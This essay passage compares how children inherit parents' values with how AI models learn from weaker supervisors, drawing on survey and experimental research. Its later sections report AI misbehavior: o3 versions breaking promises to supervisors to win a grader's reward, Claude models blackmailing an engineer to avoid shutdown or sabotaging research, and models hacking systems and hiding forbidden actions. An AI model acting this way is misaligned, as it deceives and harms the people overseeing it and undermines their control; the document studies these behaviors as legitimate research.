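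The method suits AI teachers better than human ones, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a small model but have no comparable record of a human rater's thinking. They could try to predict a rater's mistakes from hesitation, disagreement with others or past accuracy, but these are closer to the outward signs of confidence that trust functions are meant to improve on.

### When a predecessor wrote the pretraining text

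As models write more of the text on the internet, a new model may learn about the world partly from its predecessor. If the predecessor then supervises it, the new model will already have encountered its supervisor's mistakes during pretraining. This would weaken the case for treating pretraining as access to the world that is independent of the supervisor.

In Demski's account, fine-tuning on weak labels moves a student toward the most similar behavior in its pretraining data. If that data is mainly human writing, the closest match may be the behavior of capable, honest people, and the student may then do better than its teacher. But if GPT-4 had been pretrained on a lot of text from the model that later supervised it, the closest match would have been that model's behavior, including its errors. Demski therefore expects such a student to imitate its teacher easily.

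Text written by the predecessor could also turn a minority error into a majority one. In an invented example, 60% of human documents on some question give the right answer, and the predecessor gives it only 10% of the time. If the predecessor writes 30% of all the documents, the share with the right answer falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A student that favors the most common answer would then get the question wrong, though real models weigh sources in more complicated ways.

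Experiments have tested parts of this worry. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The models gradually lost the less common parts of what they had learned, a process called *model collapse*. Keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoided collapse when each generation's text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. This is probably more realistic, since the internet accumulates text. But avoiding collapse only means that quality doesn't keep falling, and a successor could still write fluently while repeating its predecessor's mistakes.

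Removing the predecessor's false statements might not be enough to restore the successor's independence. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student started from different models.

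The student in this experiment was fine-tuned only on the teacher's lists, and the effect might be weaker when such text is a small part of pretraining. Still, the result suggests that a model closely related to the teacher can absorb more from the teacher's writing than a human reader would notice. A developer who wants a successor to correct its predecessor could reserve text written before the predecessor existed, start from a different model, or let the successor test claims by running programs and consulting measurements.

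## Whether values can be checked at all

A daughter who doubts her father's claim about falling stones can drop two and watch. Suppose he also taught her that children must obey their parents for life. She can find out whether obedient children are happier and how other families live, but none of this settles whether she owes him obedience. If she stops obeying, she may have corrected his mistake, found a better way to serve something he cared about, or come to want something else.

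Intent recovery is hard to recognize when values are being passed on. When a pupil gets a sum right that her teacher got wrong, the correct answer shows that she did what the teacher was trying to convey. But an heir who understands an elder's values better than the elder did may behave exactly like one who has abandoned them.

### Correction, recovery and replacement

Take a mother who teaches her daughter never to borrow money. Years later the daughter takes out a mortgage. The change could be any of these:

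- *Correction.* The mother thought that a lender could seize everything a family owned after one missed payment. The daughter has learned that this is false.
- *Recovery.* The mother wanted the family to be secure, and the daughter judges that owning a house will make them more secure than renting.
- *Replacement.* The daughter cares more about living somewhere pleasant than about security.

A neighbor would see the same mortgage in all three cases. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of why each woman holds her view:

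| | Correction | Recovery | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change depend on something the elder got wrong? | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Does the heir still pursue the elder's wider aim? | Usually | Yes | No |
| Would the elder endorse the change on reflection? | Yes, after accepting the facts | Yes, after seeing that it serves the aim | Probably not |

The last row is the most useful in practice, because people can ask an elder. "On reflection" means after the elder has learned the relevant facts and thought through the arguments without pressure. An elder's first reaction is a poor substitute, since a parent may refuse out of stubbornness or give in to keep the peace.

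Even a perfect version of this test has a limit, because its standard is the elder's own considered judgment. A slaveholder might know every relevant fact, hear every argument and still want to keep slaves. If his son then freed them, the test would classify the change as replacement. Most people would say that the son corrected his father, but that judgment relies on a moral standard that the father rejects and the test can't supply.

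### Leaving a parent's party

Party loyalty is a convenient value to study because families often pass it on and surveys can measure it in both generations. In 1965, researchers led by Kent Jennings interviewed a national sample of American high-school seniors and their parents. They returned to the same people in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Jennings and Richard Niemi reported in 1968 that the two generations' answers correlated at 0.47 for party, but only at 0.05 for whether to allow speeches against churches.

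By 1997, many of the seniors had children old enough to interview. Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers compared the two sets of families in 2009 and concluded that parents passed on their politics in much the same way as a generation earlier. Parents succeeded most when they cared about politics and gave their children consistent signals.

Elias Dinas (2013) noticed that parents who care about politics tend to raise children who do too. Those children should learn their parents' loyalties best, but as adults they should also pay the most attention to whatever challenges them. In the Jennings data and other data from the United States and Britain, Dinas found that the children most likely to adopt their parents' views early were also the most likely to drop them later.

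The supplement to *Why does the apple fall far from the tree?* counts against the explanation that engaged parents changed parties and took their children with them. Parents' party loyalties in 1965 and 1973 correlated at 0.82 among the more engaged and 0.77 among the less engaged, so the engaged parents were slightly steadier. Family income and parents' occupations did not account for the result either. Having a parent with a university degree had a very similar effect to having an engaged one, which suggests that something broader than political talk may be involved, such as a habit of following public affairs.

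None of this shows whether the children had corrected their parents. Some of the evidence fits correction, because the changes tended to follow new experience. Dinas (2013) reports in *Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate from their parents' political views in adulthood* that children of engaged families revised their loyalties more after a major event such as a war or a scandal. But the direction of change also depended on the people around them. At university, which Dinas describes as left-leaning, children from engaged right-wing homes moved left more than children from less engaged right-wing homes. If they had gone to work somewhere right-leaning, the same attentiveness to politics might have kept them on the right.

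The American South is harder to classify. During the 1960s the civil-rights movement led the region away from the Democratic party, and most of those who moved were young Southerners from politically engaged homes. Suppose a white family's parents voted Democratic because the party had long protected segregation. A son who left the party when it backed civil rights dropped his parents' loyalty but kept their aim. By the definitions above that is a rather faithful recovery, though recovering an elder's aim doesn't guarantee that the aim was good. A daughter who stayed a Democrat because she had come to support civil rights kept her parents' loyalty and replaced their aim. A survey of party loyalty alone would record only the son as departing from his parents.

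Some young adults may depart from their parents' values without judging those values. *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes* (2009) found that genes had a sizeable influence on the political attitudes of people in their early twenties who had left home, and that this influence remained stable through adult life. A young adult's views may therefore diverge from her parents' because her surroundings no longer restrain her own temperament.

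Most children of politically engaged parents still appear to keep their parents' politics. The Survey Center on American Life (2024) reports that 62% of Americans whose parents consistently voted Democratic are Democrats today, and that people from politically united and active families are the most likely to share their parents' politics. This is compatible with Dinas's finding if such children start out much closer to their parents' views than other children do, then lose some of that extra closeness. The 62% figure relies on people's memories of how their parents voted, and the American Sociological Association's *More Than Half of 'Children' Misperceive or Reject Parents' Political Party Affiliations* shows that children often get their parents' party wrong.

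Children who outgrow their elders' mistakes copy them first. Burns and colleagues saw the reverse in some training runs, where student models improved on their supervisors first and copied their mistakes later. One likely reason for the difference is that children leave home, where the lessons end, and encounter other evidence, while a student model keeps receiving labels from the same supervisor until training ends.

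### Higher stages than one's parents

If some ways of thinking about right and wrong were demonstrably better than others, researchers could check whether an heir had improved on an elder. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought they were, and described six stages of moral reasoning that he believed people everywhere pass through in the same order. In his best-known test, a man wonders whether to steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. Answering that he might go to prison earns a low score, while answering that the right to life outweighs the right to property earns a high one. Scorers look at the reasons, so people who recommend stealing and people who oppose it can reach the same stage.

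Several teams tested parents and children in this way, including Norma Haan, Jonas Langer and Kohlberg in 1976. Berkowitz (1991), in *Talking Good*, reports that parents at higher stages tended to have children at higher stages. This correlation doesn't show which generation scored higher, because it would be perfect whether every child were exactly one stage above the parent or exactly one stage below. But scores generally rise with schooling, so people who stayed in education much longer than their parents have probably often outscored them.

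All the family studies in the review were correlational, and parents at higher stages also explained their rules more and gave their children more support, so it is hard to know what helped. A few training studies, which are more informative, found that children's reasoning developed faster when researchers taught their parents to discuss moral questions more openly. This fits the idea that an elder's reasons help an heir go beyond the elder's conclusions. But one dissertation that Berkowitz describes found no link between parents' explanations and adolescents' moral reasoning.

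Kohlberg's theory also complicates the test of endorsement, because it implies that people can see what is wrong with the stages they have left behind but can't reliably judge arguments from stages they have not reached. A mother at the fourth stage would be a poor judge of a daughter at the fifth, so her refusal to endorse the change would carry little weight, while the daughter's criticism of her would carry a good deal. The evidence that the stages are ordered in this way is indirect.

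Critics have argued that Kohlberg's stages are a particular set of values presented as a measure of maturity. According to *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, he defined the higher stages by Western ideals of rationalism, individualism and liberalism. Researchers who used his method in Chinese societies, where many people judge a child's moral worth by how the child treats elders, could not score many of the answers. A Chinese daughter who moves from duty toward individual rights would rise on his scale, though her parents might reasonably see this as replacing the values they taught her.

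Nicholas Emler and colleagues raised a related objection in 1983. They asked students to take a written test of moral reasoning as a political radical would, and conservative students scored higher than when they answered for themselves. The conservatives had apparently understood the "higher" arguments all along but preferred others. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, replied that neither moral judgment nor ideology can be reduced to the other. Among 96 members of two churches chosen for their differences, a combination of moral judgment, religious ideology and political identity correlated with people's moral thinking at 0.79. This shows that stage scores reflect something besides politics, but not that a higher score is better, which anyone checking an heir against an elder would need to know.

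Researchers can measure how much people agree without ranking them. *Early ethics* describes a 2019 study by Niklas Dworazik and colleagues, in which 56 mothers and their children aged three to six judged five dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Mother and child agreed 71.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% expected by chance. Under the formula used for similarity between language models, this gives (71.1 − 57.5) ÷ (100 − 57.5), or 0.32, so the children were already about a third of the way from chance to full agreement with their mothers. But agreement doesn't show whether a child has inherited a sound judgment or a bad one.

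### Changing views of same-sex relationships

Attitudes to same-sex relationships have changed quickly enough for surveys to record elders reconsidering a value while their heirs dropped it. The sociologist Dawn Baunach compared American surveys from 1988 and 2006 and found that opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 52%. A fall like this can happen because older people change their minds, or because they die and are replaced by younger people who never agreed with them.

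Researchers separate the two by estimating how much views shift over time among people born in the same year, and how much they differ between birth years at any one time:

total change ≈ (yearly shift within a birth year × years passed) + (difference per birth year × rise in average birth year)

Suppose opposition falls by 0.7 points a year among people of any given birth year, and is 0.45 points lower for each later year of birth. Over 18 years, the average birth year of adults might rise by 14. Changed minds then account for 12.6 points of the decline (0.7 × 18), and younger generations replacing older ones account for 6.3 points (0.45 × 14). These numbers are invented, but they give the proportions Baunach found, about two-thirds and one-third.

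Many elders, then, came to agree with what their children already thought, and the change did not come mainly from heirs outliving them. Their agreement is the kind of endorsement that suggests correction or recovery. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14% of American adults said they had changed their minds in favor of same-sex marriage. About a third of them said it was because they knew someone who was gay, and a quarter said they had thought more about it or had grown older.

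Someone who believed that gay couples could not have lasting relationships, and then met some who did, corrected a factual mistake. Someone else might have valued marriage because it binds people to care for each other, and decided that excluding some couples defeated that purpose. She returned to an aim she already had. Younger people accounted for a third of the change, and some of them had parents who opposed same-sex marriage to the end because they believed God forbade it. Those parents had not overlooked a fact about gay couples, and by their standard the children replaced a value. Whether the children also corrected one depends on whether the religious claim was true.

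Elders' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the heirs influenced it. Some parents probably changed their minds to stay close to a gay son or daughter, and some people may have followed the majority or given interviewers the answer that had become respectable. Whole generations have come to approve of things that later generations condemned. An elder's reason for changing therefore matters, and "I met people and found I had been wrong about them" is a better reason than "everyone thinks so now". Surveys seldom collect enough detail to show how many people had each kind of reason.

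### Predicting which reply people prefer

Of the tasks that Burns and colleagues tried, reward modelling comes closest to judging what people want. For each request, people compare several replies from a chatbot and choose between them. A reward model learns to give every reply a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

probability that people prefer the first reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(second score − first score))

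If the first reply scores 2 and the second scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, so whatever the reward model has learned about people's wishes, right or wrong, shapes the chatbot. Burns and colleagues tested only the reward model's accuracy and left out this training step.

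Strong students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on this task. Random disagreement among raters about the test answers would not by itself lower the PGR, because it shrinks the differences between all three scores by the same proportion. Such disagreement is common. When OpenAI trained an earlier system, InstructGPT, its raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose the true accuracies are 60% for the supervisor, 65% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, and 20% of the test answers are wrong at random. The measured scores become 56%, 59% and 68%, and the PGR is 0.25 with or without the errors.

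Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining gives a model no clear idea of which replies people prefer. This is plausible because ordinary text rarely includes two assistant answers with a note of which one OpenAI's raters liked better, whereas it contains millions of angry and delighted reviews from which a model can learn to recognize sentiment.

Letting students read the conversations first, without the ratings, produced a modest gain, which supports this explanation. The gain may not have been larger because some of what raters prefer is a choice, such as how blunt an assistant should be or when it should refuse. Reading can make a student familiar with good and bad replies, but no student, however capable, can deduce these choices from the conversations. If that explains part of the remaining gap, a stronger student would do little to close that part. Burns and colleagues did not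 test this.

### Weak labels for safety and helpfulness

Later experiments used labels with more obvious moral content. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) used very small models, mostly GPT-2 small as supervisor and GPT-2 medium as student. In the safety task, the models had to recognize requests that an assistant should not fulfil. In the toxicity task, they continued a text, and an automatic classifier rated how offensive the continuation was, so lower scores are better.

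| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.18 |
| Safety score, several supervisors voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.63 |

Ye and colleagues report a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.373 for toxicity, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Their formula gives (0.222 − 0.259) ÷ (0.200 − 0.259), or 0.63. Letting several supervisors vote slightly improved both the labels and the student, but the student did not recover a larger share of the gap.

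In the legal task, a model classified an extract from a privacy policy as relevant or irrelevant to a question. The student again improved on its supervisor, but this task is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what is just.

The safety result resembles the poor results on chat preferences, and the toxicity result looks much better. Avoiding offensive language may be easier for a model to learn because offensiveness is a familiar property of text, while deciding which requests are dangerous requires a judgment about harm. This is only a guess, because the models are so small and each task has only one result.

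In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student that has learned a value from one set of weak labels still shows it on other data. They used three collections of human and AI judgments about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, each with its own raters, instructions and style of reply. A small model supervised a larger one on a single collection, and the researchers then tested both on the others. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the student was than its supervisor in three of the trials.

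| Training method | Collection used for training | Lead on that collection | Lead on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Anthropic Harmless | 1.48 | 0.52 on RAIL |
| Anchoring | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | 4.69 on UltraFeedback, −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful |
| SEAM | HelpSteer3 | −15.67 | 9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, 6.25 on UltraFeedback |

*Anchoring* is the method that Le and colleagues propose. They keep a frozen copy of the student as it was before fine-tuning and penalize the student when its internal signals drift too far from the copy's:

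loss = mismatch with the weak labels + λ × drift from the frozen copy

λ sets how strongly the penalty restrains the student. The idea is that pretraining already gave the student a broad grasp of what makes a reply good, and that fitting one collection too closely distorts that grasp. Anchoring gave the best or joint-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it did not always transfer, as the table shows.

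Performance gap recovered (PGR) was nearly useless in these tests. One student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR above 15 on its own collection, because the supervisor and the ceiling were almost equally accurate. The same student transferred badly to another collection.

The most interesting result for the question of values comes from SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes out reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label. The student was far worse than its supervisor at predicting the judgments in HelpSteer3, but far better at predicting those in the other two collections. Le and colleagues treat the first result as a serious loss, which is sensible for a developer who wants what the HelpSteer3 raters wanted. Someone who cared about helpfulness in general might say that the student had recovered the aim behind the labels. We can't tell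 from the scores which description is right, because each collection records a different group's view of what "helpful" means.

### Where the answer key comes from

Every one of these experiments measures success against a set of answers that the researchers treat as correct.

| Experiment | Who or what supplied the answers |
|---|---|
| Chat preferences, Burns and colleagues | Human raters |
| Safety, Ye and colleagues | Existing collections of unsafe requests, with safe ones from ChatGPT |
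| Toxicity, Ye and colleagues | An automatic classifier |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Le and colleagues | The labels in each collection |

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual ways of building reward models all ultimately depend on human labels or on models that imitate human labelers. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), for example, a Qwen language model labeled pairs of replies for each of 66 values, estimating the probability that a judge who held that value would prefer the first reply, prefer the second or have no preference. The resulting answer keys, one for each value, are useful for studying how values spread during training, but they don't determine which value should take priority when honesty favors one reply and kindness the other.

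Some researchers design tests in which their assumption about what people are likely to care about determines the correct answer. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gives a model examples of a person's choices in which a moral value always comes with a superficial feature. For example, the person might always choose the option that avoids harm, and that option might always use formal language. The test then separates the two, and nine models followed the value only about 30% of the time on average. If the person cared about harm, as most people would probably assume, this seems a clear failure to recover the deeper aim. The examples fit a preference for formal language just as well, which is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

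A student may also have values that it did not learn from its supervisor. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of a reward model's leanings to the pretrained model it was built from. If a student with such leanings departs from its supervisor's labels and happens to match the answer key, it will seem to have recovered the supervisor's intent, even though it only followed the leanings it already had.

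An imperfect answer key is good enough for many tasks. People largely agree that an assistant should not help someone poison a neighbor, and a student model can usefully learn this from flawed labels. Contested values are harder to check. If researchers in 1988 had scored a student on public morals by the majority view of the time, it would have lost marks for supporting same-sex marriage. By the early 2020s, when about 70% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, it would have lost marks for opposing it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they call alignment "value-agnostic", since the same techniques could give a model harmful values.

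Without an answer key, developers could ask the people who wrote the labels whether they endorse a student model's departure from them after hearing its reasons. The same test applies to human elders, but it has a further weakness with models, because a model much more capable than its supervisors might persuade them of almost anything. Developers could check for this by having the model argue for the change with one group of people and against it with another. If 80% of the first group endorsed the change and 75% of the second rejected it, their answers would mostly reflect the model's skill at persuasion.

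## Whether the heir adopts what it understands

An heir can know exactly what an elder wants and still not want it. A boy whose mother always tells the truth may be able to predict what she would say in any situation, yet lie whenever it suits him. Weak-to-strong scores count only right answers, so a student that shares its supervisor's aim gets the same score as one that gives the same answers for another reason.

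Psychologists who study how children take on values therefore separate two steps, working out what a parent wants and coming to want it too.

### Perceiving a message and accepting it

A child has *internalized* a value when the motive for acting on it comes from within rather than from rewards, threats or supervision. Psychologists had generally argued that reasoning with children affects internalization differently from *power assertion* (commands, threats and punishment). *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (Grusec and Goodnow, 1994) proposed a model in which internalization depends on whether the child perceives the parent's message accurately and then on whether the child accepts it.

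They name three things that make a child more likely to accept a parent's position: she sees the parent's behavior as appropriate, has some motive to accept the position, and feels that the value is her own idea.

Suppose a father discovers that his daughter has taken a friend's toy. If he shouts, she may misperceive the lesson as "don't get caught." Or she may understand that taking things hurts their owners but reject the lesson because she resents the shouting. If he asks how her friend feels and she suggests returning the toy, she may come to think of honesty as something she worked out herself.

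Grusec and Goodnow also discuss goals of discipline other than internalization, including helping a child move beyond the parent's position. An heir who understands a value but rejects it may therefore still be fulfilling one of the elder's goals.

*Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary in the same journal issue, says the model best suits middle childhood and adolescence. The commentary suggests that younger children depend more on other processes, such as looking to adults for cues and reacting emotionally when something goes wrong.

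### Adolescents who misread their parents

Knafo and Schwartz (2003), in *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, studied the first step with 547 Israelis aged 16 to 18. The adolescents reported which values they thought their parents wanted them to hold, and the parents reported which values they wanted to pass on. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other and seemed warm and responsive. They were less accurate when they saw conflict over values, or when their parents were indifferent or autocratic. The result for autocratic parents is interesting because such parents may state their demands very clearly.

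*Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (2004), a smaller study of 267 adolescents by the same researchers, examined both steps. It sorted the adolescents by whether they had explored different values and whether they had committed to any.

| | Accuracy about parents' values | Acceptance of the values they perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Explored and committed | Higher | Higher |
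| Explored but not committed | Higher | Lower |
| Committed without exploring | Lower | Higher |
| Neither | Lower | Lower |

Exploration was associated with understanding, and commitment with acceptance, as we would expect if the steps are separate. But the four groups did not differ in how closely their values matched their parents', whereas the model predicts the closest match in the first group. With so few adolescents in each group, the study may have missed a real difference.

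Wanting to be like a parent doesn't guarantee sharing the parent's values. In *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents* (2012), Knafo and Schwartz found that adolescents who identified with their parents were more accepting of what they thought their parents wanted. Their values were closer to their parents' only if they had perceived their mothers' values accurately. Adolescents were less accepting when they thought their parents' words and actions didn't match.

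People tend to assume others share their values, which weakens all of these studies. Stattin and Kim (2018), in *Both parents and adolescents project their own values*, asked 518 pairs of parents and adolescents about their own values and each other's. Both generations substantially projected their own values onto the other, and neither judged the other's values very accurately. An adolescent who seems to have accepted her mother's values may only have assumed that her mother agrees with her.

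### Adopting a party the parent doesn't support

Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, used party loyalty to count failures at each step of transmission. They point out that a parent and child can agree by accident. For example, Republican parents might have two children. One knows the parents' party, wants to share it, and becomes a Republican. The other wrongly thinks the parents are Democrats, wants to be different, and becomes a Republican too. A survey that compares only the two generations' parties would count both children as having inherited their parents' loyalty.

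Ojeda and Hatemi used two American surveys, one from 1988 and the other from 2006 and 2008, that asked people about their own party and their parents' party, and also asked the parents. The "children" were mostly adults, averaging about 34 years old in the first survey and 25 in the second. The researchers sorted every answer into Republican, Democrat or neither.

| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–2008 |
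|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the parent's party and adopted it | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Knew it and rejected it | 23.3% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Had it wrong and adopted the wrong one | 18.5% | 19.0% | 20.2% |
| Had it wrong and rejected the wrong one | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Number of pairs | 4,963 | 3,466 | 2,048 |

Fewer than half of the children both knew their parent's party and adopted it. In the 1988 survey, 67% of those who were right about their mother's party shared it, and 61% of those who were wrong shared the party they thought was hers. Children seem to follow a mistaken belief about a parent's party almost as often as a correct one. But projection could produce the same pattern, because a Republican who has never asked her mother's party may assume she is a Republican too.

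Knowing a parent's party and adopting it were associated with different features of family life. Children who had often heard adults at home talk about politics knew their mother's party better, but were no more likely to adopt the party they thought she supported. Feeling supported by their parents made children more likely to adopt the party they attributed to them, but no more likely to be right about it. Ojeda and Hatemi measured support on a scale from 0 to 12. They estimated that each step toward the Democrats in how a child perceived her mother's party multiplied the odds of the child giving a more Democratic answer about her own by about 1.5 with no support and about 3.2 with full support.

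Support can therefore move a child's views further from a parent's. A son who feels close to his mother but has mistaken her views will hold the mistaken version more firmly. However, the contrast between talk and support is less clear than it seems, because each survey measured only one of them.

Hatemi and Ojeda (2020), in *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization*, found a similar pattern in three studies with 4,852 parent-child pairs. A more political home helped children recognize their parents' loyalties, while closeness to their parents made them want to share those loyalties. The children's education, a rough sign that an heir may outdo an elder, made no difference to how well they understood their parents' affiliation. But more educated children appeared more likely to reject whatever they thought it was.

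### How good the evidence is that reasons beat power

Many psychologists believe that children adopt values more readily when parents explain them than when parents impose them. Much of the evidence is only correlational. In a typical example, *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, children whose mothers relied more on power broke more prohibitions, followed rules less well and were less responsive to their mothers. For fathers, greater use of power was associated only with children breaking more of the father's prohibitions.

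A defiant child may drive a patient mother to threats, so the child's behavior could be the cause of the discipline. Parents and children also share genes that may affect temper. Children whose mothers used more power tended to view them less positively. This would fit Grusec and Goodnow's idea that children reject a lesson when the parent's behavior seems wrong, but it could equally come from years of conflict that the child started.

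Experiments would provide stronger evidence, but the training studies in Berkowitz's review largely did not test whether children adopt the values they understand. They examined how children reasoned about morality, and a child who reasons better has not necessarily adopted the parents' values.

Behavior is also a poor measure of acceptance, because obedience might look the same whatever the motive. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* explains a scale of motives from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. At one end, a child obeys because of rewards, punishment or surveillance. Further along, the pressure is internal, and the child obeys out of guilt or shame. Next, the child sees why the behavior is worthwhile. At the other end, she has made it part of a coherent sense of who she is.

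In *Flirting with resistance*, a study of middle childhood, most children said they routinely disagreed inwardly with some of their parents' messages or disliked having to comply. The study suggests that some children break rules when they don't expect a reprimand, simply to pursue their own goals.

### Models that side with the grader

A child who keeps a rule only while a parent is watching is trying to avoid punishment. In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* often scores a language model's work, for instance by running tests on its code. The model might similarly learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, rather than what its developers want. The two behaviors look identical whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

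Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One of their tests went like this:

1. They generated a large collection of invented documents, such as articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second collection reversed the two preferences.
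2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted and avoided describing how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate a described model.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor in order to finish.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

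The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
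|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version broke its promises 87% of the time in one condition and 9% in the other, where the documents had told it that its leadership wanted the task finished. It went against the leadership in both conditions, and its honesty depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

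A set of 14 coding tests from Højmark and colleagues gives some evidence that the late version had not just absorbed the documents better. The tests concerned matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader against other parties, but its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. A general improvement in learning from documents should have affected both comparisons.

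The method has other weaknesses. Anthropic has found that training on synthetic documents sometimes fails to give a model a genuine belief. Fine-tuning on either collection also made the early version break far fewer promises, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. And the tendency to side with the grader rose more on some tests than on others.

Still, these are the clearest results showing that a machine can understand what its developers want without adopting it. The late version sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its developers wanted something else, then did what it predicted would score well. It resembles the human simulator, which can have the right answer and still give the one its judges expect.

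### Teaching Claude reasons

Anthropic wanted its Claude models to adopt good conduct more broadly than their training examples required. Some of its earlier models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behavior, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4. Its main score was an average across three kinds of misconduct: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

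| Additional training | Approximate amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good choices in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training used only examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, and it had only a small effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. The advice examples were much less like the test, because the person faced the ethical problem and Claude only talked it through, but they matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text.

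The model trained on advice also did better overall in a broader audit of misbehavior than the models trained on dilemmas like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on a large, well-made set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the test scenarios.

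One worry was that a model might learn to recite the constitution without internalizing it, that is, perceive its values without accepting them. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less often, so the training seems to have done more than improve recall. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The model could report the values of a character called Claude without fully giving them as its own, as an adolescent might with her parents' values.

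The experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. To get answers that discussed ethics, the researchers instructed a model to value honesty, openness and established rules, then removed the instructions before training. These answers probably differed in tone and care as well as in how much they explained. The researchers acknowledge they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

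A later Anthropic account, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less encouraging. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved outside fictional tests, for example by hacking real people and systems and by trying to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that good scores on their tests could not rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not cover. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If so, a model's stated reasons will become a weaker guide to whether it has adopted a value, and researchers will have to look at its internal signals.

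### Similar findings with different causes

None of these three machine sources describes a weak-to-strong experiment. o3 learned from an automated grader, not from a weaker model's labels. In the Anthropic work, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much of the material it was then trained on, so the teacher was about as capable as the student.

That matters for the finding about reasons, because the effect depended heavily on how good the answers were. One step in preparing the advice was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A less capable teacher would presumably give worse answers. Human elders may have the same difficulty, since a daughter who finds a flaw in her father's reason for a rule may drop the rule, even if it was a good one.

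In both the human and machine findings, an heir can understand a value without adopting it, though probably for different reasons. A young woman might know her mother's party and reject it because of her friends, her schooling or a quarrel. The late version of o3 sided with the grader after long training in which only high scores counted. In the surveys, acceptance was more common in warmer families, but nothing in o3's training corresponds to family warmth.

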